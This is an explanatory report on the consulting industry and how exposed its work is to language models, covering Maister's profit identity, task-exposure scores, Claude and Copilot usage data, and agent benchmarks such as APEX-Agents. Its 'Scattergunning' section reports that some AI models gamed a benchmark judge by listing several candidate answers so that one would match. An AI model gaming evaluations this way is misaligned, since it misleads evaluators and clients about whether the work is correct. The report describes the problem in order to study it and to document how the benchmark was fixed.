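# AI and consulting: how far business analysis can be automated, and what that does to professional services firms

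## What do consulting firms sell, and how do they make money?

Consulting firms sell organisations expert advice and practical help. A company may hire consultants to judge whether it should enter a new market, find out why a factory loses money, install an accounting system or combine two workforces after a takeover. Consultancies, like accounting firms and IT services companies, are professional services firms, which sell the work of trained experts. The size of the consulting industry depends on what one counts. *Book Review* (Radanović, 2024), which discusses a book critical of consultants, values the industry at more than $900 billion in 2021, while *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) puts strategy and management consulting alone at several hundred billion dollars. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Management Analysts*, counted 1,077,100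 people in that occupation in 2025. Most work as consultants, though governments, banks and other companies also employ their own analysts. Median pay was $101,860 a year, about twice the median for all US workers.

Language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that read and write language and computer code. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. The model writes an instruction, such as one to open a spreadsheet or search the web, then ordinary software carries it out and the result goes back into the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. Given a folder of sales records and a question about falling margins, an agent can clean the data, run the calculations, draw the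 charts and write the report. Consultants spend much of their time on this kind of reading, calculating and writing. How far AI can replace them depends on how much of their fee pays for that work.

### Kinds of work and kinds of firm

A supermarket chain could buy several kinds of service from a consulting firm. Strategy advice would help its directors decide whether to sell online or buy a rival. Business analysis would establish which stores lose money, why, and what the chain should change. Implementation would put the recommendations into practice, for instance by installing a new ordering system and teaching store managers to use it. A corporate transformation would change the chain's processes, systems, structure and jobs in a single large programme that might run for years. Under a managed services contract, a supplier would take over running a function such as payroll or the data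 centre.

Real engagements mix these. Bijnens and colleagues asked 37 current and former consultants, mostly senior, what prompts clients to hire consultants. The most common reason was organisational redesign (59%), followed by growth strategy (56%), cost reduction and operational improvement (41% each), and merging two companies after a deal (34%). Clients now also want help carrying out recommendations.

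The best-known strategy houses are McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, whose staff number in the tens of thousands. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are several times larger, with hundreds of thousands of staff each, but most of their revenue comes from audit, assurance and tax work, so Bijnens and colleagues left them out of their data. IT services companies build and run computer systems for clients, and the largest, including Accenture, now offer strategy advice as well. Accenture's *Fact Sheet* reports revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026, about 814,000 staff and more than 9,000 clients. Only about half of that business is labelled consulting. In the quarter that S&P Global (2026) reviewed in June, Accenture earned $9.3 billion of its $18.7 billion revenue from consulting and the rest from managed services.

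### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement usually starts when a client describes its problem and asks several firms for proposals. Each proposal sets out how the firm would do the work, how long it would take and what it would cost. Winning the work is mainly the job of partners, the senior people who own the firm or share in its profits. Once the client has chosen a firm, a manager plans the work and supervises a team of more junior consultants, who collect documents and data, interview the client's staff, watch how the work happens on site and build the analysis. The team then presents its recommendations in slides or a written report. Commoncog's *The Consulting Business Model* lists the trade's nicknames for these three levels as "finders", "minders" and "grinders".

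Outsiders rarely see the details of consulting engagements, because most consultancies are private partnerships that keep their client lists to themselves. One exception is an experiment near Mumbai, which *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) first described in full. A group of economists hired a leading international consultancy to work with cotton-weaving firms that had about 270 employees on average. The factories paid nothing, so there was no bidding, but the rest resembled ordinary operations consulting. Three partners and a project manager led up to six full-time consultants, most of whom had worked with US and European multinationals.

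To work out how to run the factories better, the consultants spent a month assessing how each plant operated, with about 15 working days on each, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. They set up measurements of output, quality, inventory and energy use, and combined these with the plant's own records in a database. In a typical finding, 93% of the plants that later received the full service already recorded defects in the cloth, but only 29% monitored them daily, and none had a standard way of acting on the figures (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). At the end of the month each plant received a detailed analysis of its practices and a set of recommendations.

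Many strategy projects end with the report. Here the consultants stayed on at some of the plants for four more months to help managers introduce as many as possible of 38 standard practices, such as daily quality reviews and routine loom maintenance. Many directors doubted the advice at first, so the consultants began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones, in operations and staff management, once the early changes had shown results. They adjusted each procedure until employees could carry it out without help. A full engagement took about 75 consultant days per plant, 15 for diagnosis and 60 for implementation. After that the team advised for only about a day and a half a month while it continued to collect data.

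### Two meanings of business analysis

The month of diagnosis in Mumbai is what managers usually mean by business analysis. An analyst uses data, documents and interviews to answer somebody's question about the organisation.

Business analysis is also the name of a trade, whose practitioners mostly work on projects that change a company's systems or procedures. The International Institute of Business Analysis, its professional body, defines it as "enabling change in an enterprise by defining needs and recommending solutions" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Business Analysis Defined*). Suppose the supermarket chain has decided to replace its ordering system. A business analyst interviews store managers, buyers and warehouse staff, finds that their accounts of the present process conflict, and gets them to agree on what the new system must do. The analyst then writes this down as requirements, such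 as that the system must warn the store manager when stock of any fresh product falls below two days' sales. Programmers build the system to these requirements, and testers check it against them.

People often confuse business analysts with project managers, who look after schedule and budget (Project Management Institute, *Business Analysis*, 2017). US statistics count some business analysis work under another occupation, computer systems analyst, which had 544,400 jobs in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Computer Systems Analysts*).

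The two kinds of work share methods, and one person may do both in a single week, but strategic advice is harder to check. Users tend to discover a wrong requirement when they try the system, whereas a company may never learn that its answer to a strategic question was wrong, because it cannot run the same year again with a different decision.

### The partner pyramid

Strategy consultants usually bill by the hour, though some charge fixed fees or fees tied to results. Under hourly billing, a firm charges clients more for a junior consultant's time than it pays the junior, and the difference, after overheads, goes to the partners. A partner's income therefore depends heavily on other people's hours, which is why the typical firm is a pyramid with many juniors, fewer managers and a handful of partners. The number of staff per partner is called the firm's leverage.

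David Maister, a writer on the management of professional firms, put the economics into an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

profit per partner = margin × fees per head × staff per partner

Margin is profit divided by fees, where profit is what is left for the partners after the firm has paid everyone else. Fees per head is fees divided by staff. Multiplying margin, fees per head and the ratio of staff to partners gives profit per partner, because fees and staff cancel.

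An invented firm has 10 partners and 100 other consultants, or 11 staff per partner, counting the partners themselves. If each person brings in an average of $400,000 a year, fees are $44 million. At a 30% margin, profit is $13.2 million, or $1.32 million per partner. The identity gives the same figure: 30% × $400,000 × 11 = $1.32 million. With 15 staff per partner and the same margin and fees per head, each partner would receive $1.8 million, but the firm would need enough work for the additional staff. If it hires 40 more consultants and fees stay at $44 million, fees per head drop to about $293,000, the new salaries reduce the margin, and each partner receives less.

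In *Results and Rewards in the Multi-Group Firm* (1994), Maister split fees per head into the hourly rate and the hours billed. The invented firm could reach its $400,000 with 1,600 hours at $250. Maister called margin and billed hours "hygiene", since a firm improves them by trimming overheads or working people harder, and the gain tends to be short-lived. He called rate and leverage "health". A higher rate means that clients value each hour more. Higher leverage means that the firm has found methods and trained people so that cheaper staff can do work only senior staff could do before. An AI agent that does a junior's analysis would cost even less, but the firm may not be able to bill for its hours.

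### Why clients hire consultants

The most obvious reason to hire consultants is their expertise. A consultant who has worked with ten other retailers knows things about warehouses that a supermarket's managers do not, and can bring good practices from one company to the next. Clients also hire consultants as extra staff. One consultant in the Belgian survey said a major part of the value is that outsiders can work on a project full time while the client's staff run the business.

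Clients also hire consultants to get outside backing for a decision. A chief executive who already wants to close a division may find it easier to persuade the board and the staff if a well-known firm recommends it. Bijnens and colleagues asked the consultants and 70 academics who study management and productivity about this idea. Among the academics, 64% agreed that consultants usually help to carry out hard decisions by lending them legitimacy, as did 52% of the consultants. The groups disagreed more about whether consultants improve productivity, which 79% of consultants and about half of the academics believed. They disagreed most about whether clients usually bring consultants in to cut costs and shift money from workers to managers and shareholders, which 45% of academics and 10% of consultants believed.

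Consultants hired to back a decision can still contribute something of substance. One practitioner wrote that recommendations are "often not unique viewpoints that no internal staff has ever thought about", and that the contribution lies in bringing such views to the people who decide, in a coherent form. The demand for backing matters when estimating what AI can replace, because a language model can draft the argument for closing a division, but a board may be paying for a reputable third party to stand behind that argument.

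In the Belgian records, the median client had about 90 full-time employees, compared with two or three for firms that never hired one of the big consultancies. Among large firms, both the most and the least efficient were more likely to hire one than those in between, which fits the view that some clients want to pull ahead and others to catch up. A typical client spent roughly €245,000 to €328,000 in a year, and the median client's spending was about 1% of its payroll. More than 70% of engagements ended within a year. Some had no formal measure of success.

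### What consulting does for clients

The Mumbai experiment gives the cleanest evidence because the economists assigned firms to groups at random. It covered 28 plants in 17 firms. Every plant in the experiment proper received the month of diagnosis and the recommendations, but only those in 11 of the firms also received the four months of implementation.

The comparison isolates what implementation adds to analysis. Plants that received only the diagnosis raised their use of the 38 practices by 12 percentage points, while those that also received help with implementation raised it by 38 points. Bloom and colleagues report that, relative to the diagnosis-only plants, output at the second group rose by 9.4% and total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) by 16.6%. They estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant per year, roughly doubling. The diagnosis alone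 changed some practices, but about two-thirds of the change came only when consultants stayed to help. The sample is small, and these were family firms that had lacked routines long standard elsewhere, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a multinational.

The economists went back in 2017 with the same partners and project manager. On a scale from 0 to 1 for use of the 38 practices, the fully treated plants had scored 0.25 before the project and 0.60 after it, but were now at 0.46. The diagnosis-only plants had risen from 0.28 to 0.40, then fallen to 0.32. Practices tended to lapse when the plant manager changed or the directors were short of time. Even so, estimated output per worker was 35% higher in the treated firms than in the others. This estimate is rougher than the original ones because the budget did not cover collecting detailed output data again.

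Bijnens and colleagues studied ordinary paying clients in a rich country, Belgium. Belgian firms must report to the tax authorities each year what they have invoiced to each business customer, so the economists could trace payments to the ten largest strategy and management consultancies from 2002 to 2023. They looked for firms whose spending on these consultancies jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. This left 296 firms with full accounts for the four years on either side of the jump. On average they spent about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of the wage bill. The economists compared these clients with firms in the same broad sector that had never hired any of the ten, weighted so that their average followed the same path as the clients' in the years before the jump.

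In the five years after the engagement began, value added (sales less the cost of bought-in goods and services) per worker rose by 3.6% more at the clients than in the comparison group. The margin of error is wide, from just above zero to about 7%. Average wages rose by 2.7%, and workers' share of the firm's income did not fall. Employment fell by about 2.5%, too little to distinguish from chance, while dismissals rose slightly. There was no clear change in profitability. The gains were larger at clients that were initially smaller or less productive.

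These estimates are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Indian ones. A firm that hires consultants may be about to change course anyway, and the method cannot fully separate the effects of that change from those of the consultants' work. The usual check is to see whether clients and comparison firms followed similar trends beforehand, but it doesn't help here because the weighting forces those trends to match. The economists acknowledge these limits and decline to calculate a return on the fee. They suggest that the effect is smaller than in India because Belgian clients were already well managed.

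### The critics' case

In *The Big Con* (2023), which Radanović reviewed, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that the consulting industry weakens the organisations that rely on it. Organisations learn by doing, so governments and companies that hand difficult work to consultants stop learning how to do it and need consultants again the next time. Consultants who lend legitimacy to a decision also make it harder to tell who is responsible for it. Mazzucato and Collington do not want to abolish consulting. In *Consultants and the Crisis of Capitalism*, they write that consultants should advise openly "from the sidelines", and they object to putting consultants in charge and paying them regardless of performance.

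The evidence from companies only partly supports this. The treated firms in Mumbai learned from the consultants. Their directors copied the new practices to other plants where the consultants had never worked, and use of the practices there rose by 17.5 percentage points. Much of the improvement lasted for years after the project. The same firms also later bought more consulting than the others, which could be a sign of dependence or of satisfaction. In Belgium, most clients stopped buying soon after the first project, and Bijnens and colleagues found no sign that the gains came with lower average wages.

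But the book is mainly about the state, and the Belgian figures are little help there. Bijnens and colleagues excluded government bodies and companies that the government mostly owns. Their method also left out the few clients that bought consulting year after year, which were extremely large and often quasi-public.

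## How exposed is consulting to language models?

Economists usually estimate a job's exposure to a technology by splitting the job into tasks and working out what share of them the technology could speed up or do. A highly exposed job will not necessarily disappear, because a task that takes half as long may still need a person. For consultants, the evidence comes from ratings of what AI could do and logs of what people ask AI products to do.

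### Rating a job task by task

The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers about 1,000 occupations and more than 19,000 tasks. O*NET classifies consultants as management analysts. The careers site of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners gives "business analyst" as another name for that occupation, though business analysts who write software requirements may come under computer systems analysts instead.

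The best-known ratings date from 2023, when Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half at the same quality. Quality counted as the same if whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
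- E1: the model alone, in a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2: the model alone does not halve the time, but software built around it could.

The researchers labelled some of the tasks themselves and gave the rest to contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. Under this rubric, turning finished notes into a client report would probably be E1. Analysing a client's expenditure records would probably be E2, because in 2023 somebody first had to connect the model to the records. Watching how a warehouse crew loads lorries would be E0.

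If E1 and E2 now stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the three exposure scores are:

α (alpha) = E1

β (beta) = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ (zeta) = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound and zeta an upper bound. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight because someone has to invest in the extra software before anyone saves time.

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, 8 in E1, 8 in E2 and 4 in E0. E1 and E2 each make up 8/20, or 0.40, of the tasks, so alpha is 0.40, beta is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, and zeta is 0.80. In some calculations the researchers gave double weight to the tasks that O*NET marks as "core" to an occupation. If the 8 E1 tasks were supplementary and the other 12 were core, the total weight would be 8 + 24 = 32. Alpha would drop to 8/32, or 0.25, and zeta would drop to 24/32, or 0.75.

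Across all occupations, the human ratings averaged 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta. The paper's lists of the most exposed occupations include survey researchers, public relations specialists and, on GPT-4's ratings, accountants and auditors, but not management analysts or computer systems analysts. The closest guide for consultants is the average for occupations that, like management analysis, usually require a bachelor's degree. For these, the human ratings were 0.23, 0.47 and 0.71, and GPT-4's were 0.18, 0.51 and 0.85. On the human ratings, a chatbot alone could have halved the time for roughly a quarter of the tasks in a typical graduate job, and additional software would have raised that share to about 70%.

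Eloundou and colleagues also found that exposure was higher in occupations where writing and programming mattered more, and lower in those where critical thinking mattered more. Consulting relies on both writing and critical thinking, so these findings do not show how exposed it is. The researchers acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but often had no experience of the jobs they were rating.

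### What people ask AI to do

Conversation logs record real requests but rarely who made them. A question about market entry could come from a consultant, a shop owner or a student.

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied about 100,000 random conversations between US users and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 general work activities, such as gathering information or advising others, once for the user's goal and once for what the chatbot did. When someone asks for help with a broken laptop, the user is solving a computer problem and the chatbot is giving technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activity in common.

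The researchers then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation:

score = sum over commonly used activities of (importance × completion × scope)

The table gives figures from the July 2025 edition. Coverage is the share of an occupation's work that falls in commonly used activities, meaning those that make up at least 0.05% of use. Importance is an activity's weight within the occupation. Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished the task, as judged by another language model, and scope is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The published score averages the results for users' goals and the chatbot's actions.

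| Occupation | Rank | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Data scientists | 29 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Personal financial advisors | 30 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Management analysts | 34 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Market research analysts | 37 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Management analysts ranked 34th among nearly 800 occupations, in the top 5%. Computer systems analysts were not in the top 40. The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, and Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them only to compare occupations. A score of 0.35 does not mean that AI can do 35% of a consultant's job.

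Users of the 2024 chatbot were happiest with its help in writing, editing and research, and gave the worst feedback on data analysis and visual design. The chatbot could handle only a small part of activities such as conferring with clients and coordinating with others. It was therefore more useful for a consultant's reading and writing than for spreadsheets, charts and client meetings. The finding on data analysis is probably the most outdated, because agents can now run calculations in ordinary software.

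Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. The January 2026 edition found that workers in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). This measure also depends on the threshold for counting a task. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the 36% figure counted a task once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts.

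The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), shows what Claude produces for people at work, though it has no separate figure for management analysts. Documents and reports accounted for 20% of work conversations, explanations for 9%, email drafts for 7%, and analyses and summaries for 6%. Junior consultants produce much the same things. Plans and strategies were as likely to be personal as professional. The personal ones were often travel itineraries or workout schedules, and most of the professional ones concerned starting a business or planning online content, which suggests that company strategy is a small part of this use.

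### Augmentation and automation

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people share the work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes ("make it more casual"). Augmentation covers conversations in which the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it for feedback.

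Conversations in the Claude app split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. Augmentation made up 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, PPC Land reported. Anthropic found in its January edition that automation is more common when companies connect Claude to their own software.

How much people delegate depends heavily on the product, even when the task is the same. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median session that produced one had a single human instruction. About two-thirds of the gap in autonomy between the chat app and Claude Code came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from differences in what they were making. The even split in the app therefore partly reflects how people use a chat window, and may not last as consultants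 move to agents.

In conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn than in conversations about the tasks of the lowest-paid, and users took about 50% more turns. This looks more like augmentation than automation, because users got more from the model while staying more involved themselves. But these figures weight each conversation equally, so a quick question counts as much as a report that took all afternoon.

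Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users. Those with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced respondents tended to mention judgement, knowledge of the situation, building trust and managing people. In a consulting firm, these skills describe a partner's work better than a junior's. The survey over-represents computing jobs and heavy AI users, and it records opinions about what AI can do without testing them.

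### The official job projection

Despite consulting's high exposure to language models, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2026 that the number of management analysts would grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, to 1,186,300, compared with 3% for all occupations. The previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was 9% (O*NET OnLine, *Virginia Employment Trends*). The bureau expects organisations to want more help with efficiency and costs, and it expects growth to be fastest at smaller consultancies that specialise in one industry or function.

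This projection is weak evidence about AI, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that it assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past, adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence, and considers the uncertainty "very high". The projection is best read as an estimate of demand for consulting if AI spreads no faster than earlier technologies did. It also covers more than consulting firms, since only a third of management analysts work in professional, scientific and technical services, while 18% work for government and 14% for themselves.

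The Bureau of Labor Statistics used exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues to choose which occupations to study for AI's effects. With its new projections, it published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It combines those scores with the Microsoft and Anthropic data and two other sources. The agency warns that the categories do not forecast jobs, wages or productivity.

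Highly exposed occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree were projected to grow by 7.2% from 2024 to 2034, while those that require some college or an associate's degree were projected to shrink by 4.2%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*.

### What exposure scores leave out

#### The value of each task

An exposure score counts tasks, not the hours or results that a firm sells. In the invented occupation, zeta was 0.80 because 16 of the 20 tasks were in E1 or E2. If every task took equally long, halving the time for those 16 would save 40% of the working week. If the other four tasks, such as interviewing staff and persuading directors, took up half the week, the saving would be only 25%. In that case, even if AI did all 16 exposed tasks instantly, the consultant could at most double their output.

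The share of consulting tasks exposed to language models may also differ from the share of fees exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings changed their results little, but those ratings measure a task's importance to the job, not what a client would pay for it. For example, a board that hires a well-known firm to back a closure may care most about a partner's half-hour presentation.

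#### How tasks depend on each other

All five sources behind the government's categories treat tasks, or the abilities they need, as independent of one another. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if occupations do not divide into tasks in this way, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". In consulting, the tasks are closely linked. For example, an analyst may learn from interviewing the warehouse manager that the stock figures are wrong, whereas a model given only the figures will analyse them without that information.

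When AI speeds up some tasks, the remaining ones can hold up the whole job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a company that has reorganised its work around AI. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents. A consultancy also has to check the reports it puts its name on, which would use up some of the time it saved on drafting. Anthropic is an unusual employer and has an interest in showing that its product works, but this finding is about a limit on the product's usefulness.

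#### Demand

If AI makes a market study much cheaper, clients might commission more studies, or they might stop hiring consultants and do the work themselves. Exposure scores cannot show which will happen. Personal financial advisors have almost the same applicability score as management analysts, and automated "robo-advisors" already compete with them on their core tasks. Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their employment would grow 17.1% from 2023 to 2033, because it expected demand for human advisors to remain strong. This is also only a projection, but it shows how demand can outweigh exposure in a forecast.

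#### Newer models

The ratings also go out of date quickly. The theoretical scores in the government's categories assume AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023, and the Copilot conversations took place in 2024. Many tasks were rated E2 only because someone would have had to build software around the model. Agents that open files, search the web and run calculations now provide much of that software. If all 8 of the E2 tasks in the invented occupation moved to E1, alpha would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, while zeta would stay at 0.80. Zeta rises only when E0 tasks become exposed, as some probably have since 2023. Re-rating the tasks would update the scores, but measuring the quality of the finished work would still require tests on actual assignments.

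## How well do AI agents complete consulting assignments in tests?

Several research groups now give AI agents assignments that a manager would give a junior consultant, and grade the results. The agent gets clear written instructions and usually all the files it needs. The tests are easier than most consulting engagements because the agent does not have to query a company's databases or work out what a client with a vague question wants. They are still the most direct evidence of how much of an analyst's work an agent can finish alone.

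### A simulated project

The benchmark closest to a consulting project is APEX-Agents, owned by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers. The first edition, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), has 160 tasks each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

Before anyone wrote the test tasks, teams of professionals carried out fictional projects. In one, the consultancy NorthPoint Strategy Partners helped PureLife Wellness plan a five-year expansion into foreign markets. Team members took roles such as partner and analyst, and one expert played the client. Over five to ten days, they exchanged emails, did the research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides.

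The agent works with the files and messages the team left behind. A consulting project has about 165 files, many of them irrelevant to any one task. The agent can read the email and chat, edit documents and spreadsheets, and run code, but it cannot search the web or ask anyone a question. The people who wrote the consulting tasks estimated that each would take an experienced professional about 1.7 hours. Other experts who tried a sample of 96 tasks from the three professions took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

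Most of the consulting tasks call for a bounded piece of analysis. The largest groups are scenario and sensitivity analysis (35 tasks), analysis of surveys or interviews (31), comparison with competitors (26) and operations analysis (23). Only five call for a strategy recommendation. The agent has to produce or edit a file in 11 of the 160 tasks and replies with a message in the rest.

Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* gives an example, in which the agent combines a market share chart with customer data for a business called Brightpath. It must report three numbers:

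- the revenue from small accounting firms if Brightpath reached its target share of them
- the gap between target and actual share among large consulting firms, in percentage points and rounded down
- the revenue gap for mid-sized IT services companies, to the nearest dollar

The rubric has one pass-or-fail criterion for each number. If the gap in share is 4.8 points, the agent must answer 4, and an answer of 4.8 fails. Experts write the rubrics, and a language model applies them. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of the model's grades with those of human experts, and 98.5% matched.

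### Four ways to score the same work

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so Mercor runs each task several times. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run on a randomly chosen task passes. Pass@4 is the share of tasks on which at least one of four runs passes, and Pass^4 is the share on which all four do. The mean score is the average share of criteria met, so it gives partial credit. A run that gets two of the three Brightpath numbers right counts as 67% in the mean score and as a fail in Pass@1.

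Suppose an agent tries three tasks four times each, and passes the first every time, the second twice and the third never.

Pass@1 = (4/4 + 2/4 + 0/4) / 3 = 50%

Pass@4 = 2/3 = 67%

Pass^4 = 1/3 = 33%

Pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, is of little use to a firm unless somebody can recognise the right answer. Pass^4 requires all four attempts to succeed, so it is closer to what a manager means by reliable work.

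In January 2026 the best model overall was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with a Pass@1 of 24.0% and a mean score of 39.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on the consulting tasks, at 22.7%. In the first edition, which ran each task eight times, GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of all tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 13.4% every time. Every model scored zero on at least 40% of runs.

### Scattergunning

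In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers when the files pointed to only one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". For example, if the correct size of a market were €40 million, a model that reported "€40 million using median prices, or €52 million using mean prices" would meet the criterion, because the judge only checked whether the right figure was there. A client would not know which figure to plan for. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this.

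The files for some of the original tasks left the question open, and in such cases hedging can be the right response. Mercor's experts therefore audited the tasks three times, kept 80 for each profession and revised them so that each has a single correct answer. Where the answer depends on a convention, such as whether to use the median or the mean, the agent can find the convention in the project's emails, spreadsheets or documents. Mercor also replaced the judge with one that scores zero on any criterion for which the agent offers alternative answers, and it now warns the agent of this in the instructions. The penalty still lowered some older models' Pass@1 scores by more than 20%, but most newer models lost nothing.

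Version 1.1, released in September, therefore also tests whether an agent looks for context before it starts work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although their instructions mentioned that the messages might contain relevant information. A good part of the remaining failures came from not reading these messages. When Kimi K3 did search them, its Pass@1 improved by 29.7%, more than any other model's.

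At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.1, passing 68.6% of tasks on a single attempt (Pass@1). GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, but it passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts (Pass^4).

### Consulting scores in late 2026

By mid-November the top overall score was 84.2%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor publishes both mean scores and pass rates. This figure is a pass rate (Pass@1), since Mercor's *APEX newsletter* uses that label for an earlier version of the same ranking and gives Fable 5.1 the same 68.6%. It can therefore be compared directly with September's result.

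Consulting scores are higher still. Claude Opus 5.5 led in September, with a Pass@1 of 80.0% and a mean score of 84.7%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* shows that Gemini 4 Neon had reached 95.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 91.9% by mid-November. Mercor does not label the metric for the November scores, but the scores for the three professions are consistent with the overall Pass@1 figure. The top score was 86.9% in investment banking and 76.7% in law. Consulting had the lowest top score of the three in January and the highest by November.

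A 95.3% pass rate on 80 consulting tasks is equivalent to failing about four of them. If each task is run four times and 4.7% of runs fail, at most 4 × 4.7%, or about 19%, of tasks can have a failure, so Pass^4, the share of tasks passed in all four runs, must be at least 81%. The benchmark has almost no room left to measure further progress in consulting.

Part of the rise from 22.7% to 95.3% came from clearer tasks in version 1.1, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, so the January figure is not comparable with the later ones. The rise from 80.0% to 95.3% is a better guide to the pace of AI progress because both scores come from the same version.

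Mercor also sells AI developers ready-made training data, with more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, written by the same network of experts that builds its benchmarks. The intended-use terms in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* forbid training on the benchmark, but a developer could buy similar tasks. Models trained on them might improve faster at this style of assignment than at consulting in general. Mercor has not published which developers buy what, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain comes from such training.

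### Partial credit and complete answers

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI produces work that is mostly right but leaves out something the client needed. Its benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, was published in July and has 615 questions in 18 subjects, including 110 about strategy. The questions are drawn from 238 business school cases, each describing a decision at a real or invented organisation, and from the solutions that publishers supply to instructors. One question asks for the value of a luxury carmaker at its stock market listing and the effect of a sharp fall in a currency. Another asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture.

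Each model read the whole case and answered in one go, without tools. The researchers used language models to turn each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria and to grade the answers against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, the highest score, but met all of them on only 49.6% of the questions.

Both figures can be true because small gaps add up. If a question has five criteria, and a model has an independent 0.88 chance of meeting each one, the chance that it meets them all is:

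0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

The actual checklists average about 14 criteria per question. If omissions were independent, a model that met 88% of criteria would give a complete answer only about 17% of the time (0.88¹⁴). Sonnet 4.6 did so 49.6% of the time because its omissions clustered in the same answers. Its incomplete answers must average 77%, or (88.4 − 49.6) / 50.4, to give the overall score of 88.4%. On a typical 14-point checklist, that means an incomplete answer missed about three points.

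Requiring every criterion is harsh, as Patel and colleagues point out, and many instructors would give a good mark to an answer that missed three points. The partial score is generous because it penalises nothing outside the checklist, so an answer could meet every criterion and lose no marks for an invented market figure. The automated scores also match human opinion only roughly. In a small blind check, they had a correlation of 0.54 with the scores of annotators who had experience of business school grading.

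The average share of questions that three leading models answered fully varied by subject, from 25.8% in operations and service management to 82.5% in decision analysis, which is largely structured calculation. Among types of work, identifying business opportunities had the lowest partial score, at 70.9%. This is a core part of strategy consulting, but the estimate is based on only four questions.

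Older models did far worse. GPT-4 Turbo met 63.9% of the criteria and fully answered 13.2% of the questions, compared with 87.2% and 47.6% for GPT-5.4 about two years later. The gains have since slowed. Claude Fable 5 is a much larger model than Sonnet 4.6, but it scored 88.0% and 50.9%, which is no real improvement. The researchers suggest that its developer concentrated on software engineering. Scores may also have a ceiling below 100%, because an instructor's solution includes points that another good analyst might reasonably leave out.

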